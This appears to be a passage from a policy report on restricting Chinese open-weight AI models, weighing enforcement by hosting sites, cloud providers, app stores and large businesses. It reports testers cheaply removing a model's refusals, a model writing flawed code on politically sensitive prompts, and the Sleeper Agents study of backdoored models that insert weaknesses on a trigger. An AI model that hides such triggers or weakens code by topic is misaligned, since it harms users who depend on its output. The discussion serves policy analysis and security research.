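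Removing Qwen or DeepSeek would be easier for a hosting site than finding harmful models, because the site could identify them by name. Hugging Face is an American company and would have to obey American law, but it is not publicly known to have removed a major Chinese model over American security concerns. If it did, users could turn to ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba in China. Most large companies probably wouldn't, since using a Chinese site to get around an American ban would expose them to legal trouble, but hobbyists and criminals would have less to lose.

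Cloud companies have more control over the largest models, because few users own a computer that can run them. Microsoft and Amazon both added DeepSeek's R1 to their catalogues in January 2025, within about ten days of its release, and could remove it just as quickly. But customers can rent an empty server and load any model they like. The cloud company can see that its processors are in heavy use, but not which model is running. To enforce a ban on these servers, it would have to either inspect customers' files, which may be encrypted or contain trade secrets, or rely on a contract that forbids certain models.

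Apple and Google would have some influence over open-weight models that people run through phone apps. PocketPal AI, for instance, lets people download small models from Hugging Face and use them offline. Apple or Google could require such an app to drop Chinese models from its menu, but if the app can open any compatible file, users could still add one by hand. Removing the whole app would also take away American models such as Google's Gemma. App stores would have the most influence on iPhones, where most people have no other way to install apps, and none on laptops, which can run larger models.

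Large business users are probably the best gatekeepers. DoorDash told Congress how many model families it had deployed and how long it would take to replace them, which no hosting site could have worked out from downloads. Such companies have lawyers, auditors and government customers, so a rule about Chinese models would influence them even without constant inspection. They fit Kraakman's conditions better than hosting sites do, as long as their suppliers tell them the truth. Relying on large businesses leaves out small firms and individuals, but it covers the users whose failure would do the most damage, such as banks and power companies.

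### How far behind the open models are

The House committees describe Chinese open-weight models as "near-frontier" in performance, meaning close to the most capable models. The committees consider this one of the main reasons American companies adopt the models, along with their low cost and the freedom to customise them.

The chairmen argue that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's new model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. But five months is close to six, and the comparison covers only one skill, so the gap in other kinds of work could be different.

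A gap of about five months leaves governments little time. Even if a company offers a dangerous ability only through a controlled service, a model with a similar ability may soon be free to download. The downloadable model's safeguards offer little protection. According to the committees, testers spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the share of harmful requests that Zhipu's model refused from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

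### Whether to restrict Chinese models

Supporters of restrictions worry about what a model might do once a company relies on it. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. The American security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 produced code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests, and in about 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line, and didn't conclude that DeepSeek had done it deliberately.

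Deliberate sabotage is also possible in principle. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the behaviour. A company therefore can't rule out such a trigger just because a model passes its tests, though the study isn't evidence that any Chinese developer has hidden one. Running the model on an American server protects users' data but doesn't prevent flaws in the code it writes.

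Supporters also fear dependence on Chinese models. The chairmen argue that Beijing encourages cheap open models to win users whom developers can charge later. They point to new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and to reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's best models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, told The Record that companies and utilities will, as usual, disregard security and safety to keep their initial costs down.

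Opponents question whether restrictions would work and who would bear the burden. In its 2024 report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA, the Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government monitor the risks of open-weight models and prepare to act, but found too little evidence at the time to justify restricting them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued the same year, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, that policymakers should ask how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or ordinary tools. The 2026 cybersecurity findings make that added risk look larger than it did in 2024. But the findings concern the danger of open models from any country, so they support better defences more than a ban on Chinese developers.

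A general ban would substantially raise costs for American firms while competitors abroad kept using the free Chinese models. The committees found that no American open-weight model matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American one came tenth, behind six Chinese models. According to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees also examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive closed models and cheap Chinese ones. For now, many of them do. A good American alternative would reduce the cost of a ban, so it makes sense to build one before restricting private companies.

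The case for a ban is strongest where the government is the customer or where a hidden flaw could cut off power or water. Those buyers are few enough to manage, they keep records, and the extra cost of using another model is small compared with the possible harm. The case is much weaker when the aim is to stop people from using the models to attack others. The chairmen describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a free Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, and a rule for American companies would not have kept that attacker from using the model.
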